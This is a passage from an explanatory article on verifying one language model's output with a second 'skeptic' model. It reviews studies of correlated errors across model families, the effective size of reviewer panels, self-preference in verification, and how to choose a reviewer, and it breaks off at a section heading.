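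Newer models still often choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this is weak evidence about shared mistakes because the grouping also counts questions that both models got right.

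### Hard questions as a rival explanation

The chance rates in these comparisons treat wrong options as equally tempting and questions as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on this choice of baseline. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the Kim study. They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score exams:

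chance of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. The formula was fitted to each answer option separately, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. Allowing for difficulty sharply reduced most of the excess agreement on Helm and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

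This does not prove that the models err independently. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all of them share a misconception, it rates the question as hard, and that difficulty accounts for their agreement. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation among them, but the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models to the data. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the models on Helm err independently. On Hugging Face, the models formed two groups that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared structure exists there.

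The objection weakens the comparisons of 60% with 33% and 42% with 13%, because hard questions and tempting options could produce much of the difference. It also weakens Goel and colleagues' similarity scores, which adjust for accuracy but not for difficulty. It probably affects the trend with capability most. A weak model fails many easy questions, and its wrong answers there may be scattered, while a strong model fails mostly on questions with a trap or a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The objection applies less to the added agreement between models that share a company or architecture, because related and unrelated pairs faced the same set of questions.

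Different models also make similar errors when forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

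Two other studies accounted for the difficulty of the items and still found that models' errors were linked. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. If the models had erred independently at the same rates, their majority would have been correct about 94% of the time, but the actual figure was 72.0%. Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, and this measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. But items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so this only partly rules out difficulty as the explanation.

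Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, so the baseline accounted for wrong options that tempt many models. They then tested whether matches beyond this baseline depended on how similar the two models were. They measured similarity with a file-compression program, which makes two texts smaller together than separately if they share patterns. Pairs whose answers to unrelated prompts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes on all ten test collections. The average partial correlation was modest, at −0.22, but it suggests that something besides the questions contributes to the shared mistakes.

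The remedy for an error that both models miss depends on its cause. If the models miss it because they have similar training, a less closely related skeptic may catch it. If the task is hard for every model, switching to a different model won't help, and the skeptic needs better evidence.

### Where shared mistakes come from

The best-supported cause is a shared base model. Developers often build several products from one set of trained weights, and each product inherits what the base learned. When two Llama models both answered a question wrong on the Helm benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of the two was made by adding vision to a text model closely related to the other.

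Several studies compared error correlation within and between model families. The correlation (ρ) is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine families.

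| Study | ρ for related models | ρ for different families |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues (copies of one model) | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The difference is large for copies of one model and small for siblings, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in Kohli's panel. The three most closely correlated pairs in that panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing a model from a different family therefore lowers the correlation on average, but may not for a particular pair.

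The answer format can also cause models' errors to correlate. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the models had the same gaps in knowledge. The strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, chiefly in one very small Llama model that answered "A" 81% of the time. After Ali rotated the options and counted only questions that a model answered correctly in every position, a marginal pattern remained, tied to that Llama model and two pairs of near-duplicate models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

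Overlapping web text is a plausible second cause, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Large models learn from many of the same public pages, so an outdated description of the session library can reach several companies' models. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Training on the same public code would explain the shared errors, but so would the difficulty of writing secure C. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, and none of the studies described here did so.

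The evidence is stronger for preference training because it comes from an experiment that changed only the training. In preference training, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to make the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model family, from before and after this stage. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and accuracy also rose.

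That result concerns several runs of the same model, so the correlation partly measures how consistently the model repeats itself. Sampling more randomly lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 for a Llama model, with little change in accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preference training makes a second copy of a model a less independent checker. Preference training might also make different companies' models more alike, since the companies may reward similar answers, but the experiment did not test that.

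Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If two companies distill from the same stronger model, both of their models may learn its mistakes. Ghanem (2026) lists distillation from a common teacher model, along with shared base weights, among the dependencies that cause correlated errors. Ghanem also points out that verification standards treat a separate organization as independent if it has its own methods, managers and budget. Two organizations could meet these standards while using models derived from the same earlier model.

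Customers usually can't see links between models. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Agreement this close is unlikely to be coincidence, but it could come from distillation, a common base model or some other undisclosed link. The argument that distillation causes shared errors rests mainly on how distillation works, because the researchers who measured error correlation did not know which models had learned from which.

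The last cause is the question itself. Some wrong answers attract nearly every model, for instance because they repeat a popular misconception or look more specific than the right one. In the Colombian test, models tended to miss questions where the correct option was "both" or "none of the above" and to choose a concrete alternative. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passage. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o still had strong preferences when Bradley also removed the question and left only the options, although the option it preferred sometimes changed. Evidently, the wording of an option can attract a model by itself.

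Deceptive questions are a well-documented cause of shared mistakes, and adding more votes makes the mistakes more likely. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proves that the accuracy of a very large vote depends only on how deceptive the question is. If each model has a 60% chance of choosing the tempting wrong answer over the right one, a majority of three independent models is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time.

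### How many checkers a panel is worth

A developer who doubts one skeptic may add several more and take a vote. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent checkers such a panel is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the formula, N is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N, but correlated errors cancel less. The formula gives the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance as the average of the N correlated errors.

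| Checkers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Begin and colleagues give a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent checkers, and ten different models as about 2.2. With correlation ρ, no number of checkers can count as more than 1/ρ independent ones, so after the first few, lowering the correlation helps more than adding another checker.

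Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. Neither ten copies (67.6% accuracy) nor forty did better than a single copy (70.2%). Giving the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic, Bayesian and domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 but did not clearly change their accuracy. Different instructions can therefore provide some of the independence that a different model would, at least on these questions.

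Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel made almost no difference, and asking all the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar question sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by statistical estimates of its error pattern, recovered at most 11% of the loss from shared errors.

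Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was defined by majority opinion. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

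The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* counted as about 2.6 independent votes, so treating them as 21 votes greatly overstates the evidence. The panel still did better than any of its members, which shows that a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. The vote fell short even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors. Weaker models probably contributed as well, because the average accuracy of the 15 was about 0.75. Chen found similar losses when three models of unequal quality voted. Among models of similar accuracy, however, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

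Models from the same family can also outvote a better model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one Qwen family. On 2.5% of the questions, correlated errors in that family helped outvote the best model's correct answer.

### Questions that every model fails

The effective number is also limited because it uses only correlations between pairs. Suppose three models answer four questions and each fails two. The first model fails questions 1 and 2, the second fails 1 and 3, and the third fails 1 and 4. Every pair shares one failure, and all three models fail question 1. If the third model instead fails questions 2 and 3, every pair still shares exactly one failure, but at least one model is right on every question. The correlations are the same in both cases, but only the first case has a question that no vote could get right.

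Chen calls the share of questions that every model fails β. A method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. In Chen's test, all 67 models failed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only about 2%. Because the estimate of β rests on only 17 problems, its plausible range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

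With one generator and one skeptic, a developer can calculate exactly how often both fail from their two error rates and the correlation between their errors. This prediction gets less accurate as more models are added, so for a larger panel the developer has to count the joint failures directly.

Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model failed. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same 10 (12.7%) wrong. Most real suggestions, including code patches, have no list of options. In a programming test, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems.

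Models sometimes fail together because a question is ambiguous or lacks information they need. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models got wrong, one was ambiguous and another depended on an official resolution that the prompt did not include. Supplying the resolution might have helped any of the models, but adding a sixteenth model without it probably would not have helped.

Chen's ceiling applies to choosing among answers, but a skeptical model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a model that misunderstands how the session library renews tokens can still reject an answer by running a test in which a user returns on day 40 and gets logged out.

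## Choosing the skeptic: the same model, a sibling or another company's

The developer with the logout patch could send it to a fresh copy of the generator, to a sibling (a larger or smaller model from the same family) or to another company's model. On average, models from different families share somewhat fewer mistakes, which is a reason to choose another company's model. But if that model is worse at the task, it may miss more errors than a copy would, however different its mistakes are. The developer therefore has to weigh how capable the skeptic is against how much its mistakes differ from the generator's, and few experiments separate the effects of the two.

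### Checking answers that models wrote

Lu and colleagues made the widest comparison, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks, then judged their own answers, those of sibling models and those of models from other families. Each judge saw the problem and a proposed answer, then reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The main comparisons used the 21 post-trained models, which developers had turned from raw text predictors into assistants or reasoning models.

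Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy among accepted answers, was largest when the judge and generator came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. When the researchers let the generator retry up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer, pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

Better problem solvers gave more correct verdicts overall, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or their siblings had written. They accepted a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers. The two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models, gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

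Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while writing it, which would leave less for a second pass to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases can't confirm this explanation, because much of this rechecking only repeats the first answer. Reasoning training does seem to be involved, though. In both Qwen families, it made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking, but increased the gain from checking other families' answers.

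Part of this pattern may come from differences between the generators. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any check, while one that is right half the time can gain 50. A strong model checks a strong generator when it checks itself, but some of the models it checks from other families are weak. False acceptance isn't limited this way, but a strong generator's errors are mostly on hard problems, where any judge would miss more. A fair test needs several judges to check the same wrong answers.

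The study also measured how similar the models' solutions were. A program converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the similarity of these lists over all the problems. Among 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. A family name is only a rough guide to this similarity. For example, the "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further, so some pairs counted as different families had closely related weights. This probably made judges from other families look less useful than they are.

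The gains also depended on the task, and were larger for school mathematics, competition mathematics, Sudoku and SAT problems than for tests of common sense, science and social science. A judge can check a finished Sudoku by reading its rows, columns and boxes, even if it couldn't easily solve the puzzle, but it can't check which enzyme catalyzes a reaction without already having the answer. On questions of fact, giving the skeptic a source will probably help more than switching to a different model.

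### Whether a model accepts its own errors

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images from five collections, and all six then judged each wrong answer. They judged each one in a fresh session, without being told which model had written it. Since all 20,394 answers they judged were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a mistake.

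Some judges accept more of everything, and some generators make errors that persuade every judge. A statistical model allowed for both, which left the extra tendency of a judge to accept its own errors. The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of accepting its own wrong answer ÷ odds of accepting another model's wrong answer

The odds ratio was above 1 for all six models, ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. The skeptic in the running example passes 60 of the 200 wrong suggestions, or 30%. If that is its rate for another model's errors, it would pass about 100 of 200 errors of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 157 at 8.53. If it still rejected 80 right suggestions, the verifier gain would fall from 12.3 points to 7.8 at the lower ratio and 2.1 at the higher.

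Jin and colleagues tested whether models favor their own answers regardless of whether they are right, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. The six models accepted more of their own right answers than of other models' right answers, so a copy used as the skeptic should also raise fewer false alarms. But on average, their preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The results varied too much to predict how another model would behave, ranging from 26 points stronger for Gemma to 7 points weaker for Phi-4.

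These small models, of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, were also poor judges. When checking themselves, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and gave the wrong verdict nearly half the time. All of these verdicts came from fresh sessions without an author label, so those precautions don't remove the problem. A stronger model might overlook fewer of its own errors.

Having the model solve the question again also helped little. When a model was given the image and question without its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. The researchers graded 1,503 second attempts and found only about 8% right. A skeptic that solves the task before seeing the suggestion therefore adds little if it is a copy of the generator.

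### What a copy can still find

A second copy of the same model can still find errors if it does different work. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may catch its own mistakes. Several attempts at a task can disagree, which shows the checker where to look. The checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source for it or repeat a calculation. It can also follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. The generator had the same tools but may not have used them on the claim that was wrong.

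Jin and colleagues built a similar procedure, MirageCheck, for answers that the model has already accepted once. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, another call turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as whether a shadow lies on the left or the right. A fresh call answers that question from the image alone. A final call receives this observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the one that fits.

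MirageCheck had a false acceptance rate of 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best rival method in the study. However, the reported averages imply that its false rejection rate was higher, at about 38% compared with 26%. d′, which measures how well a skeptic separates right from wrong, therefore rises only from about 0.4 to 0.6. Much of the improvement comes from being stricter, and even the improved check would be weak.

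A self-check also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one model defends its answer against challenges from another. Accepted answers were 29 percentage points more accurate than rejected ones with a separate verifier, but 14 points more accurate when the model checked its own answers. The self-check also used a single call instead of an exchange, which may explain part of the drop.

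### Outside reviewers and planted errors

Song tested three outside models as reviewers of finished work: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reviewed the 30 Korean items by Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, which contain 150 planted errors. Each model reviewed every item three times with the original request and three times without it. Together with Claude's own earlier reviews, this made 900 sessions. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

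| Reviewer, in a fresh session | Item and request | Item only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (copy of the generator) | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The best outside result, 32.3%, is not significantly different from the copy's 28.6%. The experiment can't show that the two are equally good either, because it used only 30 items and the copy's scores varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no advantage over the copy, and its best score was about the same as the 27.1% Claude reached when it reviewed its own work in the original conversation.

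The two weaker models from other companies made small gains without the request, which is weak evidence for hiding requirements from the reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if sessions that crashed or returned unreadable output count as reviews that found nothing.

GPT-5.4 was more useful than the copy as a second reviewer. One review by the copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by the copy found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but it comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Across the available runs, every mixed pair still found more errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of copies (30.0% to 42.7%).

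GPT-5.4 may have added so much because it was a strong reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

The best reviewer also depended on the kind of item. On code, the copy scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, mainly because a larger share of the problems the copy reported matched planted errors. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the copy 24.5%, and every outside condition beat every same-model condition. Song did not test these differences, but they are a reason to try an outside model first when checking documents.

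An outsider can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge, such as reporting that a feature or tool doesn't exist when the generator used it correctly. Song searched the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms for keywords and attributed 187 (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of those, 136 were about features or tools that the reviewer treated as nonexistent. Nobody checked this classification by hand, so the figures are rough. As with a shared misconception, the remedy is to give the skeptic the current documentation.

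Song states several limits. All the items came from one generator, and each level of ability had only one outside reviewer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from the effect of its being a different model from the generator. The program that matched reported problems to planted errors might favor one model's writing style, and nobody audited its matches. The records of the copy's reviews don't include the raw output, so they can't be checked against it. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was. The pairs had equal numbers of reviews but not necessarily equal costs.

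Song also repeated the main comparison on another set of errors, using published verdicts by older models. There, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could easily be chance.

### When the outsider is the weaker model

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, as both writer and reviewer. The models wrote programs for 116 contest problems too recent to have been in their training data. One of the two then reviewed each draft without running it and returned a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests and the average cost per problem.

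| Generator | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% ($0.23) | 91.4% ($0.39) | 82.8% ($0.38) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% ($0.19) | 89.7% ($0.44) | 84.5% ($0.31) |

Claude was better at these programming problems, and its review improved GPT-5.5's drafts by 18.1 points. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse overall, repairing 3 of the 10 failing programs but breaking 13 of the 106 working ones. Using a different model as the reviewer was therefore not enough to make the review useful. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 12.9 points, so a weaker model can also gain a lot from a second attempt.

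These reviewers rewrote the program, whereas a skeptic only gives a verdict and so can't break working code. But a model that turned 13 working programs into failing ones would probably have objected to at least some of them. Claude might also have improved GPT-5.5's drafts by solving the problems from scratch. Without a draft, it solved 106 problems, two more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's work, at about half the cost.

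A weak model from another company can also be nearly useless as a skeptic, even when its results look excellent. In *Trust but Verify*, Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite checked another model's answers. Of the answers it passed, 97.3% were right, but 90.7% of the answers it rejected were also right.

Disagreement between companies' models can still stop a serious mistake. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check 12 attempts at an open problem in coding theory. Gemini approved three purported solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected. Gemini had written ten of the 12 attempts, so it approved at least one of its own. But no expert judged the three proofs, and nobody had Gemini check them repeatedly. As Xu and colleagues point out, the benefit might have come from checking a second time rather than from using a second model.

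### How often both models are wrong

A short formula shows how capability and difference combine. Let p₁ be the share of items that the generator gets wrong and p₂ the share that the skeptic gets wrong. Give each model a score of 1 on an item if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average of that product is the chance that both fail. By definition, the covariance is this average minus the product of the separate averages:

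covariance = P(both wrong) − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term represents the errors two unrelated models would share by chance, and the second represents the shared errors added by the correlation. The table below applies the formula to 1,000 items, 200 of which the generator gets wrong.

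| Skeptic's error rate | Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of the generator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 88 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 72 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 56 | 28% |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a skeptic as accurate as the generator also fails on 44% of the generator's errors. An equally accurate but less closely related skeptic, with a correlation of 0.2, fails on 36%. A skeptic with half the error rate fails on 28%, even if the correlation stays at 0.3. In this example, the more accurate skeptic is the better choice.

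Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much switching to a different model family lowers the correlation. With one of their two methods, it fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on average. At a correlation of 0.36, a sibling that is wrong on 20% of items shares 49% of the generator's errors. An outsider at 0.26 shares as many if it is wrong on 26% of items. With these figures, an outsider can be only slightly less accurate than the sibling before it loses its advantage. The formula also leaves out the correct suggestions that a less accurate skeptic would reject by mistake.

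The same formula applies to Song's data if "wrong" means that a reviewer missed a planted error. The copy missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31. Another company's model therefore still missed many of the same errors as the copy, presumably in part because some errors are hard for any reviewer.

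Two models can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers. Suppose the generator and the skeptic each solve a multiple-choice question and a program compares their answers. If the right answer is A but the generator picks B and the skeptic picks C, the mismatch still shows that at least one of them is wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, only about 53 of the 88 joint failures in the example would go unnoticed.

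A skeptic that judges a suggestion can do better or worse than such a comparison, because its verdict may not match the answer it would have given on its own. The formula is exact for undetected errors only when both models give a yes-or-no verdict on the same claim.

### Judging claims that neither model wrote

Gorbett and colleagues studied that case by giving 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, thousands of fixed claims. Some were statements of fact, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia". Others concerned the answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage, or whether a film review was positive. The researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted, on five collections of claims.

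The comparison of families used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, rather than the models' written verdicts. The researchers trained the probes on claims labeled true or false. A mass-mean probe checks whether the activity is closer to its average for true claims or for false ones. A logistic probe fits the boundary that best separates the two groups.

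| Probe | Correlation, same family → different families | False agreement, same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but false agreement fell slightly with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in pairs from different families, so they made those pairs look worse. Without them, pairs from different families had a false agreement of 8.9% with the mass-mean probe and 8.4% with the logistic probe. Even then, using a different family reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point.

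The specific pair mattered much more. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs and collections. On the short factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. The models in the least correlated pair were weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of being different.

Even the choice between written verdicts and probes affected false agreement more than the choice of model family did. When Gorbett and colleagues set the written verdicts to accept claims as often as the mass-mean probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for the written verdicts and 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of this improvement came from higher accuracy, because the probes' errors were no less correlated. This is another case in which the skeptic's accuracy mattered more than how different its errors were.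 Few developers can use such probes on a commercial model, though, because they can't read its internal activity.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lu and colleagues found clear benefits from choosing a skeptic from a different model family, while Gorbett and colleagues found almost none. The results probably differ mainly because the models were checking different things.

| Study | What the models checked | Effect of using a different model |
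|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Answers by one of the models | Larger gains |
| Jin and colleagues | Wrong answers by one of the models | Lower odds of acceptance |
| Xiang and colleagues | Programs by one of the models | Better if the reviewer was stronger, worse if it was weaker |
| Song | Errors planted in finished work | No clear effect on one review, more errors found by a mixed pair |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Fixed claims by neither model | Almost no change in shared errors |

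In the experiment with fixed claims, neither model had written the claim, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model tends to accept its own errors. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has generated. Song's experiment has a similar weakness, because Claude inserted the errors on instruction rather than making them unknowingly. A skeptic has to catch mistakes that the generator made unknowingly, so both experiments probably understate the value of using an outsider.

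The two studies with the clearest benefits tested real mistakes, but their models were small or are now old. Xiang and colleagues also tested real mistakes, with much stronger models, and found that checking by a different model that was weaker than the generator made the results worse. Most likely, a different model catches some errors that the generator can't detect in its own work, but a clear gap in ability can cancel this advantage.

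### Which model to choose

The developer should choose a skeptic first for its ability at the task, because a model that is clearly worse than the generator is a poor skeptic, whoever made it. Among models of similar ability, the developer should choose one from another family. By the estimate above, a model from another family that is wrong on 22% of items would still be a better choice than a sibling that is wrong on 20%, but one that is wrong on 30% would not.

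When the generator is much more capable than any other company's model the developer can use, a fresh copy of the generator is the better skeptic, provided it has information the generator lacked, such as test results, current documentation or a list of past failures. A sibling makes sense mainly when it is stronger than the generator, such as when a company's large model checks its small one.

If a developer can pay for two reviews, a sensible default is to get one from a copy of the original model and one from another company's strong model. Two reviews from the other company's model may work as well, but using both models is safer if the developer isn't sure which is the better reviewer. A third reviewer probably adds too little to justify its cost.

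The kind of task can settle a close choice. Song's results slightly favor a copy of the same model for code and more strongly favor another company's model for documents. In mathematics and logic, a check by another company's model of similar strength is worthwhile because a skeptic can often confirm an answer without finding it independently. For factual claims, the money is better spent on retrieving sources, since both models may have learned the same false statement.

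A small, cheap model from another company is seldom good value as a skeptic, because people have to read its false alarms. Before paying for a strong skeptic, the developer should also ask whether that model could do the original job itself. In the programming experiment, Claude alone was cheaper and slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 with a review by Claude. Using the strong model only as a skeptic may make more sense when the generator works for hours and the check takes minutes, because the strong model then costs much less to use for checking than for generating.

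The logout patch is code, so a fresh copy of the same model, given the session library's current documentation, would be a reasonable first reviewer. A fault in the login system affects every user, so a second review by a strong model from another company is worth paying for.

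## Acting on objections and on agreement

A skeptic returns either a pass or an objection. The operator (the developer, editor or analyst using the check) must act on it without knowing whether the suggestion is right. In the running example, the 1,000 suggestions fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Number | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 720 | A pass |
| Wrong, accepted | 60 | The same pass, until the error causes trouble |
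| Right, flagged | 80 | An objection that collapses when somebody checks it |
| Wrong, flagged | 140 | An objection that holds up when somebody checks it |

An operator who follows up every objection soon learns that about 64% of them are real. The 60 errors the skeptic missed look exactly like the 720 good suggestions it passed, so daily use gives little idea of how many errors it misses. If the skeptic starts missing more errors, objections become rarer, and the operator may conclude that the generator has improved.

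### What agreement is worth

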